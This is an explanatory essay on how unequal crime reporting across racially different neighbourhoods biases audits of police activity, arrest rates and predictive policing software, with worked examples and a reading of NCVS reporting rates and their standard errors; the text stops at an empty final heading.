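# Differences in crime reporting between neighbourhoods of different racial composition, and what they mean for bias audits of police data

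## How a crime becomes police data, and what a bias audit compares

Crime reporting means telling the police that a crime has happened. Police in the United States depend on it because officers see few crimes themselves, but they never learn of most crimes. In 2024, they learned of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes (Tapp and Coen, 2025, *Criminal Victimization, 2024*). These figures come from the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), which asks a sample of US households each year what crimes they suffered and whether the police found out.

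Reporting varies a great deal by type of crime. It may also vary by neighbourhood, which matters for bias audits. A bias audit tests whether police activity, or software that police use, treats groups or neighbourhoods differently without justification. An auditor might compare mostly Black census tracts (small statistical areas of a few thousand residents) with mostly white ones. A fair comparison requires knowing how much crime each group of tracts has, which nobody knows. The auditor has only recorded crime, meaning the crimes that police have entered in their files, and its relation to actual crime depends on who reports crimes to the police.

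### From a burglary to a row in a data file

Tapp and Coen estimate that 41% of burglaries were reported to the police in 2024. Some victims who don't report a crime say they fear reprisal or don't want to get the offender into trouble. Others think the police could not or would not help, or regard the matter as private or too trivial. Victims of car theft have a reason to report it, because insurers usually want a police report before they pay for a stolen car, as Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald (2022) point out in *Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd*. Victims reported 75% of car thefts in 2024, against 25% of other household thefts.

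A neighbour may call the police instead of the family, or an alarm may go off. Victims and witnesses account for around 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers at the scene for about 6%, according to figures in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024). The reporting rate is the share of crimes that become known to police because a victim, witness or other person tells them. The reporting ratio is the rate in one group of neighbourhoods divided by the rate in another.

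If someone calls 911, a dispatcher has to reduce several minutes of talk, often from an upset caller, to a code of one or two words. This creates a call for service, a request to police recorded before anyone has decided whether a crime took place. An officer then visits, closes the call with their own code, and may write a crime report.

Simpson and Orosco (2021), in *Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service*, followed 515,155 phoned-in events through these steps in Chandler, Arizona, a fairly prosperous suburb of Phoenix. Officers closed 80% of the calls dispatchers had coded as burglary as burglaries too, and 73% of those led to a burglary report. Together, these rates mean that about 58 of every 100 burglary calls ended as recorded burglaries. The figure is 38 for drug calls and 37 for assault calls.

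The other 42 burglary calls can't all be counted as burglaries missing from police data. Sometimes the man climbing through the window is the homeowner, locked out. In other cases officers file the event as a theft, decide that it does not merit a report, or later learn something that changes their understanding of the event. Simpson and Orosco used only the codes, without listening to the calls or visiting the scenes, so they could not separate false alarms from real crimes that officers left out, and an auditor with the same data can't either. Chandler is also a single, low-crime city, and officers in Chicago, or in two different Chicago districts, may not use their discretion in the same way.

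In the last step, the department classifies each report by offence, and most departments then send their figures to the FBI. Under the FBI's older summary system, police submitted counts of reported crimes for only ten serious offences. For twenty others, including vandalism and fraud, the FBI collected only arrest data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*. Older national data on vandalism therefore measure police activity rather than crime. NIBRS, which replaced the summary system, holds details of each incident.

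Researchers often combine a resident's decision to report a crime and an officer's decision to record it into one number. Wu and Frias-Martinez, for instance, define the reporting rate as the number of crimes in the police database divided by the number that happened, on the grounds that police forces almost never release the information needed to separate the two stages. This simplification is reasonable, but it hides whether a crime is missing because a resident didn't report it or because police didn't record it. The distinction matters because a bias audit is supposed to assess the police.

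### Crimes that police find themselves

Drug possession has no victim to report it, so it mostly enters police data when an officer stops or searches someone. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) call such cases discovered incidents and distinguish them from reported incidents, which residents bring to police. The distinction applies to incidents more than to offences, since residents do call about street dealing (Chandler's dispatchers coded 5,373 calls as drugs) and a patrol can come across a burglary. Still, police discover almost all recorded cases of some offences, such as possession and traffic violations. Officers in Chandler initiated more than a quarter of all logged events, and most of those were traffic stops.

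Discovered crime tracks patrols because officers can only discover crimes where they are. If patrol hours in a tract double, the count of possession offences will tend to rise, even if drug use there has not changed.

The effect can reinforce itself under predictive policing, in which software trained on past records forecasts where crime will occur and directs patrols there. Ensign and colleagues model this with one officer, two regions and an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a crime on file, and its colour shows the region. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching region and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. If visits turn up a crime 10% of the time in region A and 11% of the time in region B, in the long run the officer goes only to B, even though the rates differ by just one percentage point.

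Reported incidents dampen this loop, since residents call whether or not a patrol is nearby, but Ensign and colleagues prove that in their model reported incidents cannot remove it entirely. Even the dampening depends on the assumption that residents of both regions report in proportion to the crime they suffer, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is generous. If that assumption fails, calls pull patrols towards places where people report more, which need not be the places with more crime.

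A city's crime data therefore combines crimes reported by the public with crimes the police found themselves, in proportions that vary by offence. An auditor should be concerned mainly with who calls the police when the offence is burglary, and with where the police were when it is drug possession.

### Police records and the NCVS

Police records are the only source with enough detail to compare neighbourhoods, since they give a place and a time for each incident. Agencies serving about 96% of the country's population sent data for 2025, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). Coverage had fallen to about 65% in 2021, when the FBI briefly refused data in the old format, according to *When Crime Statistics Diverge* (Lauritsen and Lopez, 2025). *When Crime Statistics Diverge* also cites research that attributes part of the rise in recorded violence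 between 1973 and 1992 to police getting better at recording it. Recorded violence could likewise fall because a department loses staff and records less of it.

The NCVS collects data on crime from the public rather than from police records. The Census Bureau conducts it for the Bureau of Justice Statistics, part of the US Department of Justice, and in a normal year interviews about 240,000 people aged 12 or over in 150,000 households. Each household stays in the sample for three and a half years, and interviewers ask its members every six months, seven times in all, about crimes in the previous six months. For each crime, they ask what happened, where and when, what the offender looked like, whether the police found out and, if not, why not. One person usually answers for the whole household on burglary and theft.

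The survey's omissions limit its use in an audit. It excludes homicides, because it relies on interviews with victims. It also excludes crimes against shops and other businesses, and crimes against children under 12, homeless people, and people in prisons and hospitals. It does not measure drug possession, so an audit cannot use it to check police data on the offences whose detection depends most on patrols. Its sample is national, with far too few households in any one census tract to estimate a reporting rate there.

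Estimates from the National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) can also change sharply from one year to the next. The share of robberies reported to police was 42% in 2023 and 73% in 2024. That jump is a reason not to rely on a single year's figure for a single crime, particularly as only half the usual sample answered the questionnaire behind the 2024 figure. The other half answered a new questionnaire, which produced an estimate of 105 thefts per 1,000 households (excluding burglary and car theft), compared with 79 from the old one. The new questionnaire fully replaced the old one in January 2025, and Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, caution that its results are not comparable with the earlier series. Only 53% of eligible households took part that year, and there were no interviews in October or November because government funding lapsed.

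The gap between the survey and police records does not show what share of the crimes known to police goes unrecorded, because the two sources cover different people and slightly different periods, and the survey has a wide margin of error. *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) compares the two for serious violence. In 2024 the survey found 8.9 crimes per 1,000 people aged 12 or over, of which 5.3 were known to police, while police records showed 3.7 per 1,000 residents. Those figures alone suggest that police failed to record many of the crimes they knew about. But in 2020 the rate in police records was 3.8, higher than the survey's rate of 2.8 for crimes known to police, which could not happen if the gap reflected only unrecorded crime.

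### What a bias audit compares

A raw count of stops or arrests cannot show unfair treatment, because an area with more robberies may need more police. Auditors therefore divide by, or control for, a benchmark, which is a quantity that stands in for how much policing an area needs. The disparity ratio is police activity per unit of the benchmark in one group of neighbourhoods, divided by the same figure in another. If police made 300 stops per 1,000 recorded crimes in mostly Black tracts and 200 in mostly white ones (invented figures), the ratio would be 1.5, and the auditor would report that police make 50% more stops in Black tracts than crime there warrants.

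That example is the most common form of audit, which divides police activity (stops, patrol hours or searches) by recorded crime. It relies on a standard that Ensign and colleagues state explicitly for their own model, that a region with a given percentage of the crime should receive that percentage of the police. The standard refers to actual crime, but the auditor uses recorded crime instead. This distorts the comparison unless recorded crime is the same fraction of actual crime in both groups of tracts. If the benchmark includes drug offences, extra patrols also affect the comparison because they raise both police activity and recorded crime.

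Other audits divide arrests by recorded crimes, to see whether police pursue offences more readily in some places or against some people. *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023) combines police records with NCVS reporting rates and estimates that about one in two violent offences becomes known to police and one in five ends in an arrest. Police records alone would therefore show about two arrests for every five offences, double the estimated rate for all offences. The paper compares offenders by race, not neighbourhoods, but the same arithmetic applies to both. If residents of one area report a smaller share of crimes, its arrests per recorded crime overstate its arrests per actual crime by more. The paper's correction assumes that police record every crime they learn of, which is hard to take for granted given the evidence from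 Chandler.

The third form of audit tests prediction software, either by its accuracy or by where its predictions fall. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* used a model to forecast crime in Chicago for September to December 2024. It then counted false positives (predicted crimes missing from police files) and false negatives (recorded crimes the model hadn't predicted) for each ethnic group. If the software correctly predicts a burglary that the victim never reports, the prediction counts as a false positive. Accurate software will therefore appear to predict too much crime where residents seldom report it. Audits that test whether predictions or patrols fall in Black neighbourhoods more often than crime justifies also rely on recorded crime as their measure of actual crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive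 Policing* (2026), set in Baltimore, treated the crimes in the police database as all the crimes that occurred, then applied a single reporting probability to every neighbourhood. The paper lists both choices as limitations. The second excludes differences in reporting between neighbourhoods, which could bias the result.

### Two expectations about Black neighbourhoods

Whether any of this biases an audit by race depends on how reporting rates in Black neighbourhoods compare with those elsewhere. One reasonable argument suggests that rates are higher in Black neighbourhoods, and another suggests that they are lower.

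One explanation is distrust of the police. People who have watched police stop young men for little reason, and then wait a long time for a car when they need one, may come to believe that the law does not protect them. Sociologists call this belief legal cynicism when a neighbourhood shares it. People who hold it might well stop calling the police. Brantingham and colleagues cite a finding that fits this explanation. Residents make fewer calls about gunfire, relative to the amount acoustic sensors detect, in the places that have the most of it. They add that people there may simply have got used to the sound.

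The other argument is that distrust of the police does little to reduce reporting when people have nobody else to call. *Gendered Vice Complaints*, a study of 911 calls in Chicago, describes residents of poor neighbourhoods as cynical about police but reluctantly dependent on them, and notes that these neighbourhoods call 911 at higher rates. Those rates are weak evidence that residents are more willing to report, because a neighbourhood with more crime can produce more calls even if its residents report a smaller share of it. Brantingham and colleagues draw on better evidence from national survey research, which finds that Black victims tend to report crimes at higher rates than white victims, though this compares individual victims rather than neighbourhoods.

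If distrust has the larger effect on reporting, recorded crime understates actual crime more in Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere, and an audit that divides by recorded crime will exaggerate over-policing there. If the lack of alternatives has the larger effect, reporting is higher there and the same audit will understate over-policing.

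## Working out how unequal reporting distorts an audit

How far such an audit goes wrong depends on four quantities. Suppose an area suffers C burglaries in a year. Residents and other callers report a share r of them, which leaves (1 − r)C that nobody reports. Officers stumble on some of those anyway. If each unreported burglary has a chance d of coming to light that way, police learn of another (1 − r)dC. They then write up a share k of everything they know about, and the count in the file is:

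recorded crime = k[r + (1 − r)d]C

Take 100 burglaries, a reporting rate of 50%, a 4% chance of discovery, and officers who write up 80% of what they know. Callers report 50 burglaries, officers find 2 more, and about 42 end up on file. Everything in front of C is the recorded share, here 42%. (Officers may write up more of what they find themselves than of what callers tell them, in which case k needs two values.)

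The same number of recorded crimes can reflect quite different amounts of actual crime. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012) takes a police department with 1,000 recorded burglaries in 2009 and applies that year's national reporting rate of 57.3%. If police recorded every report and discovered no burglaries themselves, about 1,745 took place. In a city where victims reported only half of burglaries, the same 1,000 records would mean that 2,000 took place.

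The formula treats under-recording as a multiplier, so an area with twice the crime also has twice the missing crime. *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models* (Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing police figures for property crime with a national victim survey in 42 police force areas in England and Wales. A multiplier fitted the data better than a fixed shortfall. The police figures averaged 34.7% of the survey figures, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points between forces.

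### From recorded crime to the disparity ratio

An auditor who wants police activity per actual crime, but has only activity per recorded crime, is off by a factor equal to the recorded share. Comparing two areas means dividing one such figure by the other:

true disparity ratio = observed disparity ratio × (recorded share in A ÷ recorded share in B)

If officers write up the same proportion of known crimes in both areas, k cancels. If they also find few unreported crimes themselves, the term with d is close to zero. What remains is the reporting ratio:

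true disparity ratio = observed disparity ratio × reporting ratio

Here is an invented case in which police record every reported burglary and find none on their own.

| | Area A | Area B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual burglaries | 200 | 100 | 2.00 |
| Reporting rate | 55% | 42% | 1.31 |
| Recorded burglaries | 110 | 42 | 2.62 |
| Patrol hours | 2,400 | 1,000 | 2.40 |
| Patrol hours per recorded burglary | 21.8 | 23.8 | 0.92 |
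| Patrol hours per actual burglary | 12 | 10 | 1.20 |

Counting both reported and unreported burglaries, A gets 20% more patrol time per burglary than B. But the auditor sees only patrol hours and recorded burglaries, and A's residents report a larger share of their burglaries than B's do. On the recorded figures, A therefore appears to get 8% less patrol time per burglary, and the auditor might well recommend sending more officers there.

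### The break-even reporting ratio

The auditor doesn't know the reporting ratio, but can work out how large it would have to be to change the verdict. The true ratio equals 1 when the reporting ratio is 1 divided by the observed ratio, which in the example is 1 ÷ 0.92, or 1.09. If A's residents report at more than 1.09 times the rate of B's, A gets more patrol time per actual burglary, even though the observed ratio is below 1. With 42% reporting in B, a rate of 46% in A is enough.

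A gap that small would be unremarkable. In the English and Welsh data, a police force one standard deviation above average records 1.54 times the share of crime recorded by a force one standard deviation below average. Some of that spread comes from survey error, so Pina-Sánchez and colleagues halve it in their simulations, which still leaves a ratio of 1.24. These figures combine reporting with recording and describe areas of about 1.3 million people. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues expect more variation between smaller areas.

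The further the observed ratio is from 1, the larger the difference in reporting rates needed to reverse the audit's finding. If neighbourhood A got twice as many police hours per recorded burglary as neighbourhood B, A's residents would have to report burglaries at less than half the rate of B's residents for B to have got more hours per actual burglary.

With the reporting rates swapped, A's residents report 42% of burglaries and B's report 55%, so police record 84 burglaries in A and 55 in B. A gets 28.6 hours for each recorded burglary and B gets 18.2, a ratio of 1.57. The true ratio is still 1.2, so the auditor correctly finds that A gets more hours per burglary but puts the excess at 57% instead of 20%.

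Unequal reporting can also reverse the audit's conclusion. If the department cut A's patrols to 1,800 hours, A would get 9 hours per actual burglary against B's 10, making it the under-served area. But A would still get 21.4 hours per recorded burglary against B's 18.2, so an auditor working from police files would conclude that the department over-polices A.

### When police find the crimes themselves

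Leaving out d makes little difference for burglary. Wu and Frias-Martinez's *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* gives a figure of about 6% for the share of known crimes that come from officers at the scene. If that share holds and callers report around 45% of all crimes, d is about 5%. Using 5% for both areas in the example lowers the ratio of recorded shares from 1.31 to 1.28. Leaving out d is also fairly safe for serious violence. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a study of patrols in Pittsburgh, points out that reports of serious violence depend less than other reports on whether police are around.

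For drug possession, by contrast, suppose that nobody reports offences and that the chance of police discovering any one of them is proportional to patrol hours. Two areas each have 1,000 possession offences. Police spend 2,000 hours in one and find 100 of them, and spend 1,000 hours in the other and find 50. Both areas have 20 patrol hours per recorded offence, a disparity ratio of 1, although one gets twice the policing for the same number of offences. This audit would miss any patrol imbalance, however extreme, because its benchmark, recorded offences, rises in proportion to patrol hours.

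Real patrols won't follow that rule exactly. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* also assumes that detection depends only on the number of officers, though it notes that the software's risk rating for a place may matter too. Either way, a benchmark for patrols should not include offences that police discover.

### Under-reporting that does no harm

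Low reporting does not distort a ratio if the reporting rate is the same everywhere. If residents of both areas in the first example report half of their burglaries, police record 100 in A and 50 in B, which gives 24 and 20 hours per recorded burglary. Both figures are double the true ones, but their ratio is still the correct 1.2. The ratio would also be 1.2 if residents reported only one burglary in ten, though counts of 20 and 10 would be so small that chance alone could change the result substantially. The errors cancel only in a ratio, so an auditor who subtracts one figure from the other finds a gap of 4 hours per burglary when the true gap is 2.

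Equal reporting has to hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the benchmark combines offences, overall reporting rates can differ between areas even when victims of each offence report at the same rate everywhere. Suppose victims in both areas report car thefts and other thefts at the national rates of 75% and 25%. If A has 100 car thefts and 300 other thefts, police hear of 150 out of 400. If B has 100 of each, they hear of 100 out of 200. The reporting ratio is 0.75 purely because the areas have different mixes of theft. Auditing one offence at a time avoids the problem.

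### Arrests per recorded crime

The same formula applies to arrests, with arrests in place of patrol hours. Fogliato and colleagues found that in police records from 16 states, 49% of violent offences with a white offender led to an arrest, compared with 37% of those with a Black offender, a Black-to-white ratio of 0.76. They estimate that police records include 44% of violent offences by white offenders and 48% of those by Black offenders, a reporting ratio of 1.09. Across all offences, reported or not, the arrest rates fall to 21% and 17%, and their ratio rises to about 0.8. Unreported crime therefore explains a little of the gap. To explain all of it, the reporting ratio would have to be 1.32. The reporting estimates are rough, with standard errors of five percentage points, so the difference between 44% and 48% may not be real.

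Arrests raise a further difficulty, because reporting affects which crimes police hear about as well as how many. Suppose two areas each have 100 serious and 100 minor assaults. In both, police make an arrest in 60% of the serious cases they hear of and 20% of the minor ones.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious assaults reported | 80 | 80 |
| Minor assaults reported | 60 | 20 |
| Arrests | 60 | 52 |
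| Arrests per recorded assault | 43% | 52% |
| Arrests per actual assault | 30% | 26% |

Officers in B seem readier to make arrests, but only because B's residents don't report minor cases. Correcting for the reporting gap gives A more arrests per actual assault. That difference is real, but officers didn't cause it, since they treat any given case identically in both places. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) makes the general point that using criminal activity as a benchmark may identify a disparity without identifying a bias. An auditor who wants to know how officers treat the cases that reach them should compare serious cases with serious and minor with minor.

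The data give some support to the pattern in the example. Fogliato and colleagues find that victims are less likely to report incidents without injuries, and that a serious injury roughly doubles the odds of an arrest for robbery or aggravated assault. In police records alone, offences involving a firearm seem less likely to end in arrest than those without a weapon. That difference disappears once the analysis accounts for unreported crimes, possibly because victims tend to report incidents involving guns.

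Callers can also report people who have done nothing wrong. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (Han, Miller and colleagues, 2024) shows that this alone can reverse an audit's finding. Suppose officers act against 30% of guilty people reported to them and 5% of innocent ones, regardless of race. If 20% of reported white people are innocent, officers act against 25% of reported white people. If callers are quicker to suspect Black people, so that half of those they report are innocent, officers act against 17.5% of reported Black people. An auditor comparing these rates would find police biased against white people, although the only bias in the example is callers' bias against Black people.

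Han and colleagues think something like this happened in New Orleans. Using 911 calls and police stops from 2014 to 2020, they found that in most of the districts with a clear difference, police took action more often against reported white people than against reported Black or Hispanic people. In New York they found the reverse. Over-reporting by callers would explain the New Orleans result, but so would officers treating white suspects more harshly, and we can't tell which is true from the observed data. The method also assumes that people in the same circumstances are equally likely to offend whatever their race, and it uses police districts as a proxy for circumstances, although New Orleans has only eight districts.

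### Predictions scored on recorded crime

An audit that tests prediction software against police records can miss the effect of unequal reporting entirely. Suppose the east and west of a city each have 100 burglaries a year, and residents report 60 in the east and 30 in the west. Software trained on police files forecasts 60 and 30, and the next year's files contain the same numbers. An auditor comparing error rates finds no error on either side of the city. Yet if police assign patrols in proportion to the forecast, the east gets twice as many for the same amount of crime. Software that forecast the true 100 burglaries in each area would seem to overshoot by 40 in the east and 70 in the west.

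Detecting this distortion requires knowing about crimes nobody reported, so researchers have simulated them. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, generated six years of artificial crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using victimisation and reporting rates from a survey of about 10,000 residents. They deleted the unreported crimes and trained a forecasting model on the rest. Each day the model selected the 50 squares of the city, each a kilometre across, where it forecast the most crime.

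In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime in half a year, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of victims reported the crime, the lowest rate. The model gave the district only about a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. In Kennedy, where 13% of residents were victims and 28% of victims reported the crime, the model picked 26% too many hot spots. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it.

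Akpinar and colleagues deliberately used a model that closely matched the process generating the crimes. When they trained it on all the crimes, including the unreported ones, it selected about the right number of squares in every district. The errors therefore came from the reporting rates. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crime, made much the same errors.

Scoring predictions against police records can also penalise attempts to correct for unequal reporting. Wu and Frias-Martinez's model is designed to forecast actual crime, and its predictions are fairer but less accurate than those of ordinary models. The accuracy score compares predictions with recorded crime, so a successful correction could lower it as much as a failed one. A lower score therefore doesn't show whether the correction worked.

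Software that predicts whether a person will reoffend has a similar weakness, because developers train and test it on arrests. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) finds in two criminal justice datasets that even a small bias in how arrests reflect offending can put an audit's conclusions in doubt.

### Why a regression control does not help

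Many auditors use a regression rather than a simple ratio. They estimate how police activity varies with the racial composition of a tract while "controlling for" recorded crime. This looks more sophisticated, but it carries over the same error. Suppose that police activity P really follows this equation:

log P = a + b log C + cZ

Z is 1 for mostly Black tracts and 0 for others. The auditor wants c, the difference in policing at a given level of actual crime, and b measures how closely police activity follows crime. Having no figure for C, the auditor puts in recorded crime instead. Its logarithm is log C plus the logarithm of the recorded share. If the recorded share in mostly Black tracts is m times the share elsewhere, the regression attributes the difference to race, and the estimate of c becomes:

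c − b log m

In the patrol example, with A as the mostly Black area and b equal to 1, the true c is log 1.2, or 0.18, and log m is log 1.31, or 0.27. The estimate is 0.18 − 0.27 = −0.09, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.92, the same wrong answer as before. Adding more tracts makes the auditor more confident in this answer without correcting it.

Statisticians call the general difficulty with benchmarks the denominator problem, and *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) classifies it as a form of omitted variable bias. Here, the omitted variable is the share of crimes that are recorded. Controlling for income as well would remove only the part of the reporting gap that income accounts for.

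Regression also introduces an error even if the share of crime recorded is the same on average in both groups of tracts. If the share varies randomly from tract to tract, recorded crime is a noisy measure of actual crime, and the regression underestimates how strongly police respond to crime. It then attributes to race some of the policing that is due to crime. Suppose mostly Black tracts have twice the crime, police respond in exact proportion, and a fifth of the variation in (log) recorded crime among tracts of the same racial composition is noise. After adjusting for recorded crime, the auditor will find about 15% more policing in mostly Black tracts, even though there is no disparity.

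Pina-Sánchez and colleagues show the same spillover in simulations based on English and Welsh data. With about 40% of crimes recorded and moderate variation between areas, errors in the crime figures inflated the coefficient on a different variable, perceived disorder, by at least 10%. They assume the errors are unrelated to the other variables in the regression. A racial gap in reporting breaks that assumption and adds a systematic error to the random error. Where Black residents report more, the two errors bias the audit in opposite directions, and the auditor can't tell from the regression which is larger.

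A racial gap in crime reporting can bias an audit by race because the errors it creates in police data are systematically related to what the audit is evaluating. Researchers sometimes dismiss errors in police data as random noise, but the reason Levitt (1998) gives for doing so applies only when the errors are random and crime is the outcome of the study. Such errors make estimates less precise without biasing them.

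The table below shows the direction of the error for a group of neighbourhoods, A, relative to a comparison group, B, assuming that police record the same share of known crimes in both and find few crimes themselves. It leaves out random noise.

| Form of audit | If A's residents report a larger share of crimes | If A's residents report a smaller share of crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol hours, stops or searches per recorded crime | Understates policing of A | Overstates policing of A |
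| Arrests per recorded crime, used to estimate arrests per actual crime | Understates arrests in A | Overstates arrests in A |
| Arrests per recorded crime, used to judge how readily officers arrest | Officers in A seem too reluctant, if the extra reports concern minor crimes | Officers in A seem too eager, if the missing reports concern minor crimes |
| Accuracy of software trained and scored on recorded crime | Hides excess predictions in A | Hides missing predictions in A |
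| False positives of software that correctly forecasts actual crime | Too few in A | Too many in A |
| Regression of police activity on race, controlling for recorded crime | Estimate for A is too low | Estimate for A is too high |

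## Reading victim surveys for differences by race and income

The NCVS is the main national evidence on whether Black Americans report a larger or smaller share of crimes than other people, although it describes victims rather than neighbourhoods. Tapp and Coen give the share of violent victimisations that became known to police, by the victim's race. In the table below, the white and Black groups exclude Hispanic people, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Tapp and Coen's published standard errors.

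| Victim | 2023 | Range | 2024 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41.9% | 37–47% | 48.0% | 41–55% |
| Black | 55.7% | 44–67% | 50.7% | 37–65% |
| Hispanic | 47.8% | 38–58% | 48.0% | 34–62% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 29.3% | 13–45% | 40.1% | 18–62% |

The Black-to-white reporting ratio is 1.33 in 2023 and 1.06 in 2024, so an auditor would get quite different results depending on the year used. Suppose police make 1.5 times as many stops per recorded crime in mostly Black tracts as in mostly white ones, and residents of both kinds of tract report crimes at the national rate for their race. The disparity ratio, corrected for reporting, is then 2.0 with the 2023 figures and 1.6 with the 2024 figures.

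The survey counts a crime as reported if anyone told the police, including a witness or a school official, or if officers were already at the scene. Its percentages therefore include some crimes that officers discovered themselves. They correspond to r + (1 − r)d in the formula for recorded crime, rather than to r alone, so an auditor who uses them should not add a separate allowance for discovery.

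### Reading the standard errors

The standard error measures how much a survey percentage typically varies from one sample of households to another. For Black victims in 2023, it was 5.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 44% to 67%. About 95% of the samples that interviewers could have drawn would give an interval containing the true figure.

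The intervals are wide because violent crime is rare. About 1.45% of people aged 12 or over were victims of it in 2024. The old questionnaire, which produced the 2024 figures above, went to only half of that year's sample, and the 109,341 people who answered it each represented about 2,600 Americans. At that ratio, the 2024 figure for Black victims is based on the answers of no more than about 200 people, and the figure for Asian victims on about 70.

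Halving a sample multiplies standard errors by roughly 1.4. The standard error for white victims rose from 2.5 points in 2023 to 3.4 in 2024, and the standard error for Hispanic victims rose from 5.0 to 7.2.

To compare two groups, the auditor needs the standard error of the difference between them. This is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors if the two estimates are independent, which is roughly true here. For Black and white victims in 2023 it is √(5.74² + 2.48²), or 6.25 points. The gap was 13.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 26 points. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The two groups' separate intervals still overlap slightly, so checking for overlap is a poor test of a difference.

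In 2024 the gap was 2.7 points, with an interval from −13 to 18. The fall of 11 points between the two years has a standard error of 10, so it is not good evidence that the gap closed, and Tapp and Coen found no significant change for any racial group. The low figure for Asian victims in 2023 is also uncertain. It is 12.6 points below the figure for white victims, but the difference has a standard error of 8.5.

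Audits use the ratio of the two rates rather than the difference. If p is a reporting rate and s its standard error, the standard error of the logarithm of the reporting ratio is approximately

√[(s₁/p₁)² + (s₂/p₂)²]

The 2023 figures give an interval of 1.05 to 1.68 for the Black-to-white reporting ratio. The 2024 figures give an interval of 0.77 to 1.44, which is consistent with Black victims reporting substantially less often or substantially more often than white victims.

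### Income

The income figures are less stable than the figures for race. These are also shares of violent victimisations that police learned of:

| Household income | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $25,000 | 39% | 56% |
| $25,000–$49,999 | 54% | 43% |
| $50,000–$99,999 | 41% | 44% |
| $100,000–$199,999 | 50% | 51% |
| $200,000 or more | 35% | 49% |

The poorest households had the second-lowest reporting rate in 2023 and the highest in 2024. Depending on the year, an auditor using a single year's figures might conclude that poor victims avoid the police or that they depend on the police. Reporting did not rise or fall steadily with income in either year.

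The rise of 17 points among the poorest households is statistically significant, with a standard error of about 6. But Tapp and Coen compare the two years for 23 groups, defined by sex, race, age, marital status and income. If those comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce at least one change this significant about one time in seven.

A change in the kinds of crime explains part of the rise. In these households, crimes more serious than simple assault (an assault with no weapon and no serious injury) rose from 48% of violent victimisations in 2023 to 61% in 2024. Victims report these crimes more often than simple assaults. If the poorest victims had reported both kinds of crime at the national rates for each year, their overall reporting rate would still have risen, from 46% to 53%. That accounts for 7 of the 17 points, though some of those 7 come from a national rise in the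 reporting of serious violence, which may itself be due to chance.

### Crime types and sources of error beyond sampling

Reporting of serious violence rose from 51% to 60% nationally. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Jeff Asher thinks the smaller sample is the most likely reason. Reporting of rape and sexual assault fell from 46% to 24%, while reporting of robbery rose by 31 percentage points. The robbery increase is nearly four times its standard error, so it is statistically significant by the usual test. But the sample contains so few robberies that the standard error is itself a rough estimate.

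Property crime is common enough to give steadier results. Between 2023 and 2024, the reporting rate went from 42% to 41% for burglary and from 72% to 75% for car theft, and stayed at 25% for other thefts. The rate for simple assault, the most common violent crime, also changed little, from 41% to 40%. The yearly bulletin breaks reporting down by race and income only for violent crime. Someone auditing burglary patrols should not use those ratios, but can calculate separate figures for burglary from the survey's public data files.

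Standard errors measure only sampling error, which comes from surveying some people rather than everyone. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, points out that the survey's confidence intervals leave out errors in people's answers and any bias from those who don't take part. About 49% of the people selected in 2024 answered. In 2025 the figure was about 41%, since Truman and Tapp report that 53% of households took part and 78% of the eligible people in them gave interviews.

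Weighting the answers to match the population cannot fully correct for non-participation. People who want nothing to do with the government might refuse both the interviewer and the police. If so, the survey overstates reporting, most of all in the groups with the largest share of such people. Suppose half of Black victims and half of white victims take part, and 50% of the participants in each group report their crimes. If non-participating white victims also report at 50% but non-participating Black victims report at 30%, the overall rates are 50% for white victims and 40% for Black victims. The true Black-to-white reporting ratio is then 0.8, although the survey shows 1. Interviewing more people in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without removing this bias.

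### Why pool several years

Averaging several years reduces the sampling error. The simple average of the 2023 and 2024 reporting rates is 53.2% for Black victims and 45.0% for white victims, a ratio of 1.18 with an interval of about 0.98 to 1.43. This suggests that Black victims report more often, in line with the earlier survey research that Brantingham and colleagues cite, but the interval includes 1, so it does not rule out equal reporting.

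Pooling four years of data as good as those of 2023 would halve the standard error of the Black–white difference, cutting its margin of error from 12 points to about 6. The real gain would be a little smaller because successive samples share some of the same households. The Bureau of Justice Statistics itself pooled data from 2020 to 2023 to compare reporting by crime type and by where victims live, according to the Office of Justice Programs' *BJS Releases Reporting to Police by Type of Crime and Location* (2025).

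A pooled rate is an average over its whole period, so it cannot show whether reporting changed partway through. An auditor who applies it to a single year has to assume that reporting stayed about the same. An auditor also should not average results from the new questionnaire with those from the old one.

### A new questionnaire gives a different amount of crime

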